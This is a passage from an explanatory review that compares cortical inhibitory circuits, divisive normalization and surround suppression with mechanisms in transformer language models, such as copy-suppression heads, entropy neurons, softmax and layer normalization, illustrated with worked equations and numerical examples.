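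$$E = h_E - h_I, \qquad I = E + \tfrac{1}{2}h_I$$

With $h_E = 10$ and $h_I = 2$, the excitatory activity is 8 and the inhibitory activity is 9. If $h_I$ rises to 4, the excitatory activity falls to 6 and the inhibitory activity to 8, so the inhibitory cells fire less even though they receive more external input.

The inhibitory cells fire less because most of their drive comes from the excitatory cells. If both populations adjust to their inputs at the same speed, the extra input first raises $I$ from 9 to about 9.5. This lowers $E$, and each unit drop in $E$ removes 2 units of excitation from the inhibitory cells. That loss soon exceeds the extra 2 units from outside, so $I$ falls below its starting value, dips slightly below 8 and then settles at 8.

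The effect requires excitation that would run away by itself. If $I$ stayed fixed at 9 while $E$ rose by chance from 8 to 8.1, the first equation would give an input of 8.2, then 8.4, then 8.8, and so on. Replacing the 2 in front of $E$ in that equation with a general weight $w$ shows where the behaviour changes. Each extra unit of $h_I$ then changes the inhibitory activity by

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{3 - w}$$

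This is negative when $w$ is greater than 1, which is also when the excitatory population is unstable without inhibition. Above 3, it is unstable even with inhibition. With $w = 0.5$, raising $h_I$ from 2 to 4 raises $I$ from 4.2 to 4.4, as one would expect. The paradoxical fall can therefore show whether a circuit depends on inhibition for its stability.

Tsodyks, Skaggs and colleagues discovered the effect in a model of this type and described it in *Paradoxical Effects of External Modulation of Inhibitory Interneurons* (1997). They confirmed their main conclusions with more realistic spiking cells and compared some of the model's predictions with recordings from the rat hippocampus. In 2020, Sanzeni and colleagues reported that stimulating inhibitory cells with light could lower inhibitory firing in the visual, somatosensory and motor cortex of mice.

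Carlson, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo evidence for paradoxical suppression of inhibitory cells*, looked for the effect during normal vision. They imaged excitatory and inhibitory cells in ferret visual cortex while adding stripes at right angles to a cell's preferred ones, which suppresses its response. Both types were strongly suppressed, and most inhibitory cells came close to the largest reduction the measure allows. Carlson and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary. This fall in inhibitory activity would occur in an inhibition-stabilized network if the inhibitory cells received more drive. But the activity of both types would also fall in an ordinary network if the added stripes reduced the excitation reaching the cortex, as it does in the equations with $w = 0.5$ when $h_E$ falls. Stimulating the inhibitory cells directly is a cleaner test because the experimenter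 knows which input has changed.

Other evidence that inhibition stabilizes the cortex is less direct. *Inhibitory control of correlated intrinsic variability in cortical networks* cites recordings from awake animals in which a stimulus produced much more inhibition than excitation at the cell body. When the animals ran, both excitatory and inhibitory cells fired more, with a larger increase in the inhibitory cells, and fluctuations in network activity became smaller.

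A suppression neuron in an ordinary transformer can't show the paradoxical effect. If a researcher increases the input to a neuron in layer 23, the change in its output affects only later layers. The activations of neurons in earlier layers have already been computed for that token, so their excitation of the neuron can't decrease in response.

### One sign for each cell

An interneuron's sign follows mainly from its transmitter, but L10H7's sign depends on its trained weights. GPT-2's design would also allow the same head to promote the words it attends to. Dahiya and Blondin provide more direct evidence of a learned sign in Pythia-410M. They took a checkpoint from a stage of training when the model did worse than chance on the name task and copied in the fully trained weights of the single suppressing head. This closed 67.9% of the gap to the fully trained model. Also copying the weights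 of the eight heads that most strongly write the correct name brought this to 88.1%. Much of the suppression therefore depends on weights that changed during training.

After training, L10H7 lowers the logits of nearly all the tokens it attends to, but a gated neuron can still add its output vector in one text and subtract it in another. The cortex might use two cell types to produce effects in both directions. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, He and Wu (2026) present a theory of cortical circuits in which some signals must be able to raise or lower a cell's activity. They assign these signals to inhibition paired with disinhibition, for instance SOM cells and the VIP cells that inhibit them.

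Artificial networks that obey Dale's principle show what a closer match would require. Eyono and colleagues built theirs on work by Cornford and colleagues (2021), which had found that such networks can perform about as well as ordinary ones. In the basic version, excitatory units in one layer drive the next layer both directly and through a group of inhibitory units:

$$h^I = W^{IE}h^E, \qquad z = W^{EE}h^E - W^{EI}h^I$$

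Here $h^E$ is the activity of the earlier layer, $h^I$ is the activity of the inhibitory units, and $z$ is the input to the next excitatory layer. None of the weights or excitatory activities is negative. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$z = \left(W^{EE} - W^{EI}W^{IE}\right)h^E$$

The matrix in brackets can have entries of either sign. If a unit excites a target with a weight of 1 and an inhibitory unit with a weight of 2, and the inhibitory unit inhibits the target with a weight of 1.5, the first unit's net effect on the target is $1 - 2 \times 1.5 = -2$. An excitatory unit can therefore suppress a target, but only through an intermediate inhibitory cell, and most pyramidal cells have to suppress their targets this way.

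One could make a suppression neuron obey Dale's principle by splitting its output between an excitatory unit and an inhibitory one. Forcing all its output weights to be positive would achieve little, because a later component could still read the residual stream with negative weights. The stream's coordinates can also be negative, and their signs are arbitrary. A transformer that obeyed Dale's principle would need non-negative activations, fixed signs on both sides of every connection, and extra inhibitory units to do the subtraction.

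When Eyono and colleagues trained inhibitory units to normalize a layer, the units received input only from the previous layer. They had to predict the activity of the layer they were normalizing, whereas layer normalization in a transformer measures it. A network with separate subtractive and divisive units came closer to the target average and spread of activity than one with only subtractive inhibition. This may be one reason the cortex has more than one kind of inhibitory cell, although real interneurons don't separate subtraction and division so cleanly.

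### Targets and local wiring

An interneuron affects the cells on which it forms synapses, whereas a suppression neuron writes to the residual stream, and any later component whose input weights align with its output vector will respond. A neuron that lowers the logits of years may also reduce the activation of later neurons that respond to a predicted year. Adding another such component would require no new connection from the suppression neuron.

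Of GPT-2's components, S-inhibition heads have the most specific targets. They change the queries of the name movers but not the OV circuits that copy the chosen name. This is loosely comparable to a SOM cell weakening the inputs on one dendrite of another neuron while the rest of that neuron works normally. However, signals along the same route can also make a name mover attend to a chosen item in a list, so the route does more than weaken inputs.

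Interneurons mostly act on nearby cells, but a transformer has no single equivalent of physical distance. A feed-forward neuron is local in the text because it works at one token position at a time. Its effect can still reach across many layers, since what it adds in layer 4 remains in the residual stream at layer 23 unless another component removes it. The attention head L10H7 also writes only at the current position, but it can use information from a word hundreds of tokens back.

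A cortical interneuron also does not affect all its neighbours equally. When Wilson and colleagues stimulated single PV and SOM cells and scanned many possible targets, each cell affected only a subset of the cells within reach. In *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex*, researchers imaged the responses of PV cells and their neighbours in mice, then measured connections between the same cells in slices of brain tissue. The two-way connections between PV cells and nearby pyramidal cells varied in strength, which suggests that each PV cell mainly exchanges signals with part of the local population. PV cells were nevertheless less selective than pyramidal cells across 288 visual stimuli. This comparison included 240 PV cells and 8,427 neighbouring cells that lacked parvalbumin.

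Because interneurons have two-way connections, weakening neurons match them better than suppression neurons in general do. In He and Wu's theory, each interneuron enforces a rule about which cells may not be active together. It receives excitation from those cells and inhibits the same cells, with output weights proportional to its input weights. A weakening neuron similarly subtracts what it detects, but it acts only once per prediction. L10H7 also makes a single subtraction, and often leaves the repeated word as the leading prediction. The interneuron in the theory builds up its inhibition for as long as the cells break the rule, and the interneuron and the cells keep affecting each other until their activity settles.

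### Recurrence and looped models

Generating text creates one loop in an ordinary transformer, because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. A repeated phrase can make further repetition more likely. L10H7 lowers the probability of words that the model is about to copy, so it might limit this runaway repetition, which would be a modest parallel to stabilization in the cortex. The measurements of L10H7 described so far come from single predictions on fixed text, so they don't show whether it has this effect. A more relevant test would be to remove the head while the model writes long passages and count the repetitions.

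Looped language models pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before predicting a token. Some also have a prelude, layers that run once before the block, and a coda, layers that run once after it. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified the neurons of four looped models with the method Gurnee and colleagues developed for GPT-2.

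Ouro, a model from ByteDance with 1.4 billion parameters, has no prelude or coda, so its prediction and suppression neurons sit in the repeated block, whose 24 layers ran four times in training. In the other models, these neurons tend to be in the coda. The count is less reliable for models with gated neurons, such as the one adapted from Llama, because the weights alone don't show which way a gated neuron usually pushes the logits.

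The suppression neurons in Ouro resemble interneurons more than those in GPT-2 do, because their output can affect their own input on the next pass. If they stabilized the loop, one might expect Ouro to settle more readily than the other models. Blayney and colleagues tested for settling by running each model's block 128 times and measuring how far the stream at each pass was from its final state. The other three models quickly settled into a pattern in which each layer produced nearly the same output on every pass, but Ouro kept drifting.

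This doesn't show that suppression neurons cause the drift. Blayney and colleagues also examined untrained 12-layer networks with random weights, which can't have learned suppression neurons. Most of the designs settled if the block received a fresh copy of the original input on every pass, and none did without it. Ouro doesn't receive that copy, and its arrangement of normalization steps prevented the untrained networks from settling even when they received the copy. Design choices therefore seem to explain much of the difference.

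For some of the models, Blayney and colleagues write one pass through the block as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e)$$

where $x_t$ is the stream after $t$ passes, $e$ is the original input, $A$ and $B$ are matrices, and $R$ contains the contributions of the attention heads and neurons. If $R$ were absent, the stream would settle only if the largest eigenvalue of $A$, in absolute size, were below 1. In three trained models that Blayney and colleagues adapted this analysis to, all converted from ordinary language models, the value was between 0.45 and 0.52. In small models where they set it directly, a value of 0.25 gave stable behaviour. With a value of 1, the stream kept growing, and predictions became worse when the model ran for more passes than it had in training.

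In the cortical example, the excitatory population multiplies its own activity by 2, and inhibition has to offset this growth. The stable looped models shrink what they carry from one pass to the next, so this part of the loop needs no inhibition. The linear calculation leaves out the heads and neurons in $R$, which could still make the loop more or less stable.

The suppression neurons in Ouro may just sharpen a prediction at the end of every pass, as similar neurons do once in GPT-2. Ouro's predictions become more accurate towards the end of each pass, and the early layers of the next pass then move the stream away from a form that the unembedding can read. To test whether the neurons stabilize the network, researchers could add input to them on every pass and check whether their activity eventually falls, as it does in an inhibition-stabilized network. Blayney and colleagues located the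 neurons but did not run this test.

### Attention heads built from cortical cells

Some researchers propose a deeper correspondence, in which brain circuits carry out the computation of an attention head. Inhibition has a role in these proposals, but a different one from what the name "inhibitory head" suggests.

*Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (Granier and Senn, 2025) models attention in circuits between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with every cortical area. In the model, the thalamus sends the cortex information about each item in a sequence. Pyramidal cells near the cortical surface receive a query on one set of dendrites and a key on another, and multiply them. The result controls how strongly deeper pyramidal cells pass on a value. One cortical area acts as one attention head, and another part of the thalamus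 adds up the outputs of several areas.

The usual softmax would be hard for these cells to compute, so Granier and Senn use a form called linear attention. The weight that item $i$ gives to item $j$ is

$$\kappa_{ij} = \frac{\phi(k_j)^T\phi(q_i)}{\sum_{j'}\phi(k_{j'})^T\phi(q_i)}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key and $\phi$ makes their entries positive. Interneurons supply the division by the sum. If three items have matches of 6, 3 and 1, the inhibition divides each by 10 and gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every attention head in the model needs this inhibition, including heads that raise the words they attend to.

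The model is consistent with several existing findings, including that superficial pyramidal cells control the gain of deeper ones. However, it needs a separate small column of cells for every pair of items, with copies of the same synaptic weights in each, and Granier and Senn leave open how the brain would learn those weights. A head like L10H7 would be a further difficulty because each area's outputs travel to the thalamus along the axons of pyramidal cells, which are excitatory. To suppress a word, the circuit would need either an additional inhibitory relay or a way to represent suppression as reduced excitation.

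In *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads*, Garavaglia and Giunti (2026) ask whether groups of pyramidal cells and interneurons in language areas of the temporal lobe could be functionally organized like an attention head, even if they used different mathematics. In their proposal, inhibition is involved in matching queries with keys. Some pyramidal cells carry query signals to a second group of pyramidal cells. Interneurons carry the key signals and contact the axon endings of the query cells, where GABA can reduce the release of glutamate. The key therefore changes how well the query gets through without sending a separate signal to the receiving cell.

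That arrangement resembles attention in that one signal determines how the network transforms another. But if GABA only reduces transmission, an active key cell weakens the match. Key cells would have to fall silent for the items that should receive attention, or weak transmission would have to count as a strong match. Garavaglia and Giunti don't require ordinary multiplication, so either is possible, but they don't work out which would happen.

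In Garavaglia and Giunti's model, values come from excitatory cells, which promote the growth of new contact points on the dendrites of a third group of cells. It is unknown whether this growth can happen quickly enough for language processing. Garavaglia and Giunti also leave open what the biological counterpart of the softmax is, and say that the proposed circuit has yet to be shown to exist in the temporal lobe.

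Even if one of these circuits exists, that wouldn't make L10H7 a counterpart of an interneuron. L10H7 lowers the logits of words because its OV circuit has a negative diagonal. In both proposals, excitatory cells carry the values, while interneurons normalize the attention weights in Granier and Senn's circuit and carry the keys in Garavaglia and Giunti's.

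## Competition through shared scaling: softmax, layer normalization and cortical normalization

In Granier and Senn's circuit, interneurons divide each attention weight by the sum of all the matches. A transformer does this kind of division with the softmax formula, both inside its attention heads and when it turns logits into probabilities. Softmax makes words compete for probability even in a model with no suppressing heads or neurons. Layer normalization divides the whole residual stream by a measure of its size, and a few neurons act through it to make predictions less certain.

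### Competition built into softmax

Let $S$ be the denominator of the softmax, so that $p_j = e^{z_j}/S$. Raising the logit of a different word, $z_i$, leaves the numerator of $p_j$ alone but increases $S$ at the rate $e^{z_i}$. The probability of word $j$ therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i} = -\frac{e^{z_j}\,e^{z_i}}{S^2} = -p_i\,p_j \qquad (j \neq i)$$

Probabilities are positive, so this rate is negative for every other word in the vocabulary. It is also proportional to $p_j$, so all the other words lose the same fraction of their probability. In the example with logits of 5 for "love", 4.5 for "war" and 3 for "peace", raising the logit for "love" by 0.1 lowers the probability of each other word by about 5.7% of its value. "War" falls from 34.8% to 32.8%, and "peace" from 7.8% to 7.3%.

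A fall in a word's probability is therefore poor evidence that some component suppressed it. In that example, L10H7 subtracted 1.6 from the logit of "love", which lowered its probability from 57% to 21%. A prediction neuron that added about 1.8 to the logit of "war" would also bring "love" down to 21%. However, "peace" rises to 14% when the head lowers "love" and falls to 3% when the neuron raises "war".

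A component can even raise a word's logit and lower its probability. If a component changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta_k$, the probability of word $j$ changes by about

$$\Delta p_j \approx p_j\left(\Delta_j - \sum_k p_k\,\Delta_k\right)$$

A word's probability rises only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average rise across the vocabulary. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logit of "love" and 0.5 to the logit of "war". The weighted average rise is about 0.75, so the probability of "war" falls from 35% to 26%. The skew test for suppression neurons uses an unweighted average over the vocabulary instead. This is convenient because the result doesn't depend on the text, but the test can give the wrong answer about what a neuron does in a particular sentence.

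### The cortical equation

Carandini and Heeger (2011), in *Normalization as a canonical neural computation*, argue that the brain repeats a few standard computations in many regions, and that divisive normalization is probably one of them. Researchers developed it to explain responses in the primary visual cortex. In its common form, the response of cell $j$ is

$$R_j = \gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_k D_k^{\,n}}$$

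where $D_j$ is the cell's own drive, the sum runs over a pool of cells, $\gamma$ sets the maximum response, $n$ is an exponent and $\sigma$ is a constant. In the visual cortex, $n$ is usually between 1 and 3.5.

This equation explains why a cell responds less to its preferred stripes when stripes at right angles, called a mask, are added, even if the mask doesn't drive the cell at all. The mask drives other cells in the pool, so it enters the denominator but not the numerator. If $\gamma = 60$ spikes per second, $\sigma = 10$, $n = 2$ and the drive equals the percentage contrast of the stripes, preferred stripes at 20% contrast give a response of $60 \times 400/500 = 48$ spikes per second. Adding a mask at 20% contrast reduces the response to $60 \times 400/900$, or about 27.

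Setting $D_k = e^{z_k}$, $\gamma = 1$, $n = 1$ and $\sigma = 0$ turns the equation into the softmax. Both rules divide by a pooled total, which produces competition. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* also describes cortical normalization as competition that arises because the whole population scales each unit's response. The equation also predicts that a weak stimulus can excite a cell when presented alone but reduce the cell's response to a better stimulus, much as the neuron above raised the logit of "war" but lowered its probability.

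However, the match depends on treating $e^{z}$ as the drive, and no component before the softmax has that value. If the logits are the drives, doubling them all squares the ratio between any two probabilities, whereas doubling every drive in the cortical equation leaves the ratio between any two responses unchanged.

Softmax also has no $\sigma$. In the cortical example, $\sigma$ makes the response to the preferred stripes fall to 12 spikes per second at 5% contrast. Without it, the cell would fire at 60 spikes per second at any contrast, because the drive would cancel from the top and bottom of the ratio. A language model's probabilities add up to one however weak the evidence is, so they can't all fall together.

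Softmax and cortical normalization also differ in their pools. Raising the logit of "love" lowers the probabilities of "hate" and "Tuesday" by the same fraction, because every token has equal weight in the pool. In the visual cortex, similar features tend to normalize each other more than dissimilar ones, according to *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex*. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted the pool to recordings from macaques that viewed natural images and found that the pool depended on orientation. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that normalization differs between cortical layers in its spatial scale, tuning and timing, so a single area may have more than one pool.

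The program that runs a transformer calculates $S$, and no neuron carries it. In the cortex, some physical process must do the division, but an interneuron need not perform it. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* treats normalization as a computation that several mechanisms could implement, and cites evidence for recurrent amplification, in which cells boost each other's weak inputs more than strong ones. So even a perfect fit to the equation would not show which cells are responsible.

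### Layer normalization

Before the unembedding, GPT-2 applies layer normalization to the final residual stream $x$:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

Layer normalization computes the mean and variance over the coordinates of the stream, of which GPT-2 Small has 768. The model then multiplies each normalized coordinate by a learned number and adds another. Newer models such as Llama use a variant that doesn't subtract the mean but still divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

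Layer normalization resembles the cortical equation more closely than softmax does, because it uses squares instead of exponentials. It comes very close to normalizing a vector, which means dividing the vector by its length. Carandini and Heeger explain that the cortical computation gets its name from this operation.

| | Cortical normalization | Softmax | Layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A cell's drive, raised to a power | The exponential of a logit | A coordinate of the stream, minus the mean |
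| Pool | Many cells, often with more weight on similar ones | All tokens, with equal weight | All coordinates, with equal weight |
| Constant in the denominator | Matters for weak stimuli | None | Tiny, to avoid division by zero |
| What does the division | Cells and synapses | A formula | A formula |

A neuron can exploit this division by writing a vector that barely changes any logit but makes the stream longer. The denominator grows, and every logit shrinks by the same factor. If the neuron's vector $w$ is at right angles to the stream, the factor is

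$$\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert w \rVert^2}}$$

where $x$ and $w$ are the vectors after subtracting their means. If the stream has a length of 100, a vector of length 10 shrinks the logits by only 0.5%. Halving them takes a vector of length 173. Neurons of this kind therefore need large output weights or very strong activations.

Halving the logits of "love", "war" and "peace" gives 2.5, 2.25 and 1.5. The probabilities change from 57%, 35% and 8% to 47%, 36% and 17%. The order stays the same, as it does for any positive factor, whereas subtracting 1.6 from "love" alone put "war" first. (In GPT-2, the learned numbers that the model adds after the division don't shrink, so the order can occasionally change.)

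### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that work this way by looking for large weights. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. In one copy of GPT-2 Medium, neuron 945 in layer 23 had the 15th-largest weights, yet its effects on the logits varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron. Layer 23 is the last layer, so the neuron has no later components to act on, and its large weights seemed to have almost no effect.

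The researchers fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the denominator of the final layer normalization, while the true next token mostly kept its rank. They also increased the entropy of the prediction,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the three-word example, halving the logits raises it from 0.88 to 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10. Gurnee and colleagues called this an entropy neuron.

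They also found a neuron in layer 22 whose output vector points nearly the opposite way (cosine −0.886). Increasing its activation reduced the denominator and made the predictions more certain. Adding a vector can shorten the stream only by cancelling part of it, so the stream must already have contained a component opposite to this neuron's output. GPT-2 Small has a similar pair with stronger effects.

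Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that forcing a neuron to take unusual values doesn't show that the model uses it to control certainty. In some cases, a higher activation of the entropy neuron even lowered the entropy, possibly because the residual stream already had a component opposite to the neuron's output, so adding that output shortened the residual stream vector.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied the activity that these neurons have on ordinary text. They mean-ablated each neuron in the last layer and measured the average size of the change in loss, which is the neuron's total effect. Then they repeated the ablation with the denominator of the layer normalization fixed at its original value. The share of the effect that passes through the denominator is

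$$1 - \frac{\text{effect with the denominator fixed}}{\text{total effect}}$$

If ablation changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 with the denominator fixed, the share is 80%.

One experiment compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. Fixing the normalization denominator made no significant difference for the random neurons but removed much of the entropy neurons' effect. About 80% of the effect of entropy neurons passed through the denominator in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B. In Pythia and Gemma 2B it was only 30% to 40%, so the mechanism is common but matters more in some models than in others. The usual calculation of a component's direct effect on the logits holds the denominator fixed, so it would miss most of the effect of the strongest of these neurons.

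Stolfo and colleagues also explained how such a large vector can have so little effect on the logits. They used singular value decomposition to rank the directions in GPT-2 Small's stream by their effect on the logits, and the last dozen or so had almost none. This is surprising because the unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so it could use every direction. The six entropy neurons write almost entirely along the directions with almost no effect. Using these directions to add length to the stream vector leaves the model with slightly less capacity to represent words.

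Dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero, may encourage this arrangement. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that were trained identically except that one used dropout on the residual stream. In that version, the weakest directions had even less effect on the logits.

A neuron can also make a prediction less certain without shared scaling. Stolfo and colleagues found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Surprisingly, this brings the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies, which suggests that the model would otherwise overpredict common tokens. Unlike shared scaling, such a neuron can change the ranking of the tokens, so a rise in entropy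 isn't enough to identify shared scaling.

### Hedging on repeated text

Induction heads make GPT-2 Small very confident on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens, repeated each one, and recorded the activity of the six entropy neurons. Four of them changed substantially in the second half. When the researchers capped the activity of neuron 2378 in layer 11 at its average from the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated six-token sequences, it fell by up to 20%.

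Attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 also counteract the model's predictions on repeated text, but they lower the predicted token's score, whereas neuron 2378 makes the whole prediction less certain and usually leaves that token ranked first.

L10H7 and neuron 2378 also respond to different information. L10H7 needs information about which word the model is about to copy. To find out what drives neuron 2378, the researchers forced L5H1, the strongest induction head, to attend only to the first token of the text. The neuron's average activation on repeated text fell from about 9 to about 4. But when they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. That average contains almost no information about any particular token, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to whether the text is repeating. The signal probably reaches the neuron through other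 components, since L5H1 has little direct effect on it.

In ordinary text, neuron 2378 slightly increased the loss when the model was right and reduced it when the model was confidently wrong. For example, after the token "Mes", the model strongly but wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron limited the loss. The invented example shows the same trade-off. Halving the logits increases the loss by 0.21 if the next word is "love", but reduces it by 0.04 if the word is "war" and by 0.79 if it is "peace".

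Wang and colleagues guessed that L10H7 and L11H10 help the model hedge. There is better evidence that neuron 2378 does, because its effect on the loss depends on whether the model's confident guess is right, and it acts directly on confidence.

### Closer to a mask than to an interneuron

If divisive inhibition means reducing many responses by a common factor, entropy neurons match it better than L10H7 or the suppression neurons, which lower the scores of selected words and can change which word ranks highest. An entropy neuron preserves the ranking, much as PV cells in some experiments scaled a pyramidal cell's responses without changing which stimulus it preferred.

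But an entropy neuron adds to the pool, and the layer normalization formula divides by the result. The mask has the same role in the cortical equation, where it increases the denominator without contributing to the recorded cell's numerator. The formula corresponds to the interneurons responsible for normalization, so a closer cellular counterpart to the entropy neuron would be a pyramidal cell that excites those interneurons but has almost no direct effect on the cells they inhibit.

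A cortical interneuron nearly always inhibits its targets, whereas an entropy neuron can make a language model's prediction more or less certain, depending on what the residual stream already contains.

The match also looks different when we compare firing rates with probabilities instead of logits. Multiplying every logit by a factor $s$ replaces $e^{z_j}$ with $(e^{z_j})^s$, which corresponds to changing the exponent $n$ in the cortical equation without changing the rule for the pool. Models of visual cortex usually treat $n$ as a fixed property of the cells. An entropy neuron thus behaves like a mask only at the layer normalization step. Its effect on the probabilities is to change how sharply the softmax separates strong candidates from weak ones.

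It is harder to support the claim that normalization serves the same purpose in the cortex and in language models. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* lists several functions of cortical normalization, including keeping responses in a usable range, reducing redundancy and preventing runaway excitation, but not hedging against confident mistakes. It also lists efficient learning, which is one reason for using layer normalization in artificial networks.

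### Interneurons in place of the formula

The experiments by Eyono and colleagues come closest to a direct link because they replaced the formula with inhibitory units. The units gave the full benefit for learning only when the researchers also normalized the error signals. Without that step, at the largest range of brightness, the networks with inhibitory units had similar activity to those with the formula, but the weight changes pointed in quite different directions.

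The reason is that shared scaling also affects learning. Raising the input to one unit changes the mean and spread that layer normalization uses for every unit in the layer, so each unit's weight changes must take the others into account. Let $\delta_i$ be the error signal for unit $i$ before this correction, $\hat z_i$ the unit's normalized activity, and $n$ the number of units. Differentiating through the formula gives a corrected signal:

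$$\hat\delta_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}}\left(\delta_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \delta_j - \frac{\hat z_i}{n}\sum_j \delta_j \hat z_j\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the layer's activity and $c$ is a tiny constant. The first sum subtracts the average error, the second removes the part of the errors that follows the pattern of activity, and the factor in front rescales the result. Eyono and colleagues applied each operation alone. Subtracting the average error gave accuracy statistically indistinguishable from layer normalization's, both with unaltered images and with the largest range of brightness. Each of the other two alone gave significantly worse results.

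One inhibitory cell could plausibly subtract an average. If three units have errors of 4, 1 and 1, subtracting the average of 2 leaves errors of 2, −1 and −1. The last two errors have changed sign, so those units' weights now change in the opposite direction. Eyono and colleagues observed such reversals and don't know why the reversals can help learning.

A real interneuron wouldn't have equally strong synapses from every cell, so it couldn't calculate an exact average. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it would get 1.6 instead of 2 in this example. Eyono and colleagues proved that for random positive weights that sum to one, the error approaches zero as the number of units grows. In their networks, which had 100 to 500 excitatory units per hidden layer, a single inhibitory unit with fixed random weights worked about as well as exact subtraction.

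The task may favour this result because it shifted the brightness of whole images up or down, which is the kind of variation that subtracting an average addresses. The researchers' divisive units also broke Dale's principle, since their starting weights could be negative. Eyono and colleagues suggest that SOM cells might normalize error signals on the upper dendrites of pyramidal cells, where such signals may arrive. They offer this as a hypothesis about the algorithm, and their model assumes that the error signals are already available within the layer.

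## Surround suppression and copy suppression compared

In the normalization example, a mask laid over a visual cell's preferred stripes lowers the cell's response. In surround suppression, stripes beside the receptive field can also lower the response, although they can't make the cell fire by themselves. Surround suppression is perhaps the cortical effect most similar to copy suppression, because in both cases a signal weakens when it matches its context.

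### A grating that grows too large

In the basic experiment, researchers widen a patch of stripes, called a grating, until it extends past a cell's receptive field. Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Nature and Interaction of Signals From the Receptive Field Center and Surround*, recorded from 352 V1 cells in anaesthetized macaques. They centred a circular drifting grating on each cell's receptive field and varied its diameter from 0.15 to 15.7 degrees of visual angle. A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. As the grating grew, the cell's response typically rose to a peak and then fell to a lower, steady level.

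They measured the fall with a suppression index:

$$SI = \frac{R_{opt} - R_{supp}}{R_{opt}}$$

Here $R_{opt}$ is the response to the best disc and $R_{supp}$ is the response to very large discs. A cell that fires at 50 spikes per second for the best disc and 31 for very large ones has an index of 0.38, the average for the 305 cells in this analysis.

For cells with receptive fields near the centre of gaze, the disc that evoked the strongest response was 0.8 degrees across on average, and suppression levelled off at 2.5 degrees. For cells far out in the visual field, these sizes were 2.1 and 6.9 degrees. The surround was typically about 3.2 times as wide as the centre. This ratio is probably an underestimate, because the responses of 123 of the 305 cells were still weakening at the largest disc, and the researchers used that disc's diameter as the surround size for those cells.

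The same stripes can excite or suppress a cell, depending on what else is on the screen. One cell responded best to a disc 1.3 degrees wide. Adding a ring of stripes from 1.3 to 2.7 degrees reduced this response by 20%. But when the researchers added the same ring to a larger ring that did not excite the cell by itself, the response rose to about 30% of its maximum.

Cavanaugh and colleagues also tested whether the surround subtracts from the response or divides it. In 66 cells, they varied the contrast of the centre and the surround separately and fitted three models. One multiplied the response by a factor that depended on the surround's contrast, another in effect reduced the contrast of the centre, and the third subtracted a fixed amount. Subtraction fitted best in fewer than a quarter of the cells, though the average differences in fit were small. Large gratings pushed only 2 of 106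 cells below their spontaneous firing rate, which is hard to explain if the surround simply subtracts.

Surround suppression depends on orientation as well as size. In a companion paper, *Selectivity and Spatial Distribution of Signals From the Receptive Field Surround*, Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002) combined eight directions of drift in the centre with eight in the surround for 34 cells. When the centre had a cell's preferred stripes, a surround with the same orientation and direction reduced the response by about 40% on average. Surround stripes drifting the opposite way were about half as effective, and those at right angles suppressed least. *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity* also reports orientation-tuned surround suppression in a human patient, recorded at two electrodes in visual areas next to V1.

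The surround orientation that suppresses a cell most can change with the orientation of the centre stripes, rather than always matching the cell's preference. Cavanaugh and colleagues found some evidence for this in broadly tuned cells, which respond to enough centre orientations to test it. Other recordings show the effect more clearly. When the centre stripes tilt 20 degrees away from the cell's preference, the most suppressive surround tilts by nearly as much.

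### More inhibition or less?

The obvious explanation is that a larger stimulus activates more cells around the recorded one, and these excite interneurons that inhibit the recorded cell more strongly. If so, the cell's inhibitory input should rise as its response falls.

Experiments in mice support part of this account. In 2012, Adesnik and colleagues reported that SOM cells respond more strongly to larger stimuli, and that reducing their activity weakens surround suppression in pyramidal cells. *Locomotion Controls Spatial Integration in Mouse Visual Cortex* describes the evidence for SOM cells in mice as convincing, while noting a wider debate about whether inhibition causes surround suppression.

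However, in *Inhibitory Stabilization of the Cortical Network Underlies Visual Surround Suppression*, Ozeki, Finn and colleagues (2009) recorded from inside cells in cat V1 and found that a cell receives less inhibition as well as less excitation during surround suppression. The cell fires less because it loses more excitation than inhibition.

A year later, Haider and colleagues reported the opposite, also in anaesthetized cats. Inhibition became stronger when a natural movie covered the surround as well as the centre. The two studies used different stimuli, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but neither result can be generalized to all surround suppression.

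### How extra drive can reduce inhibition

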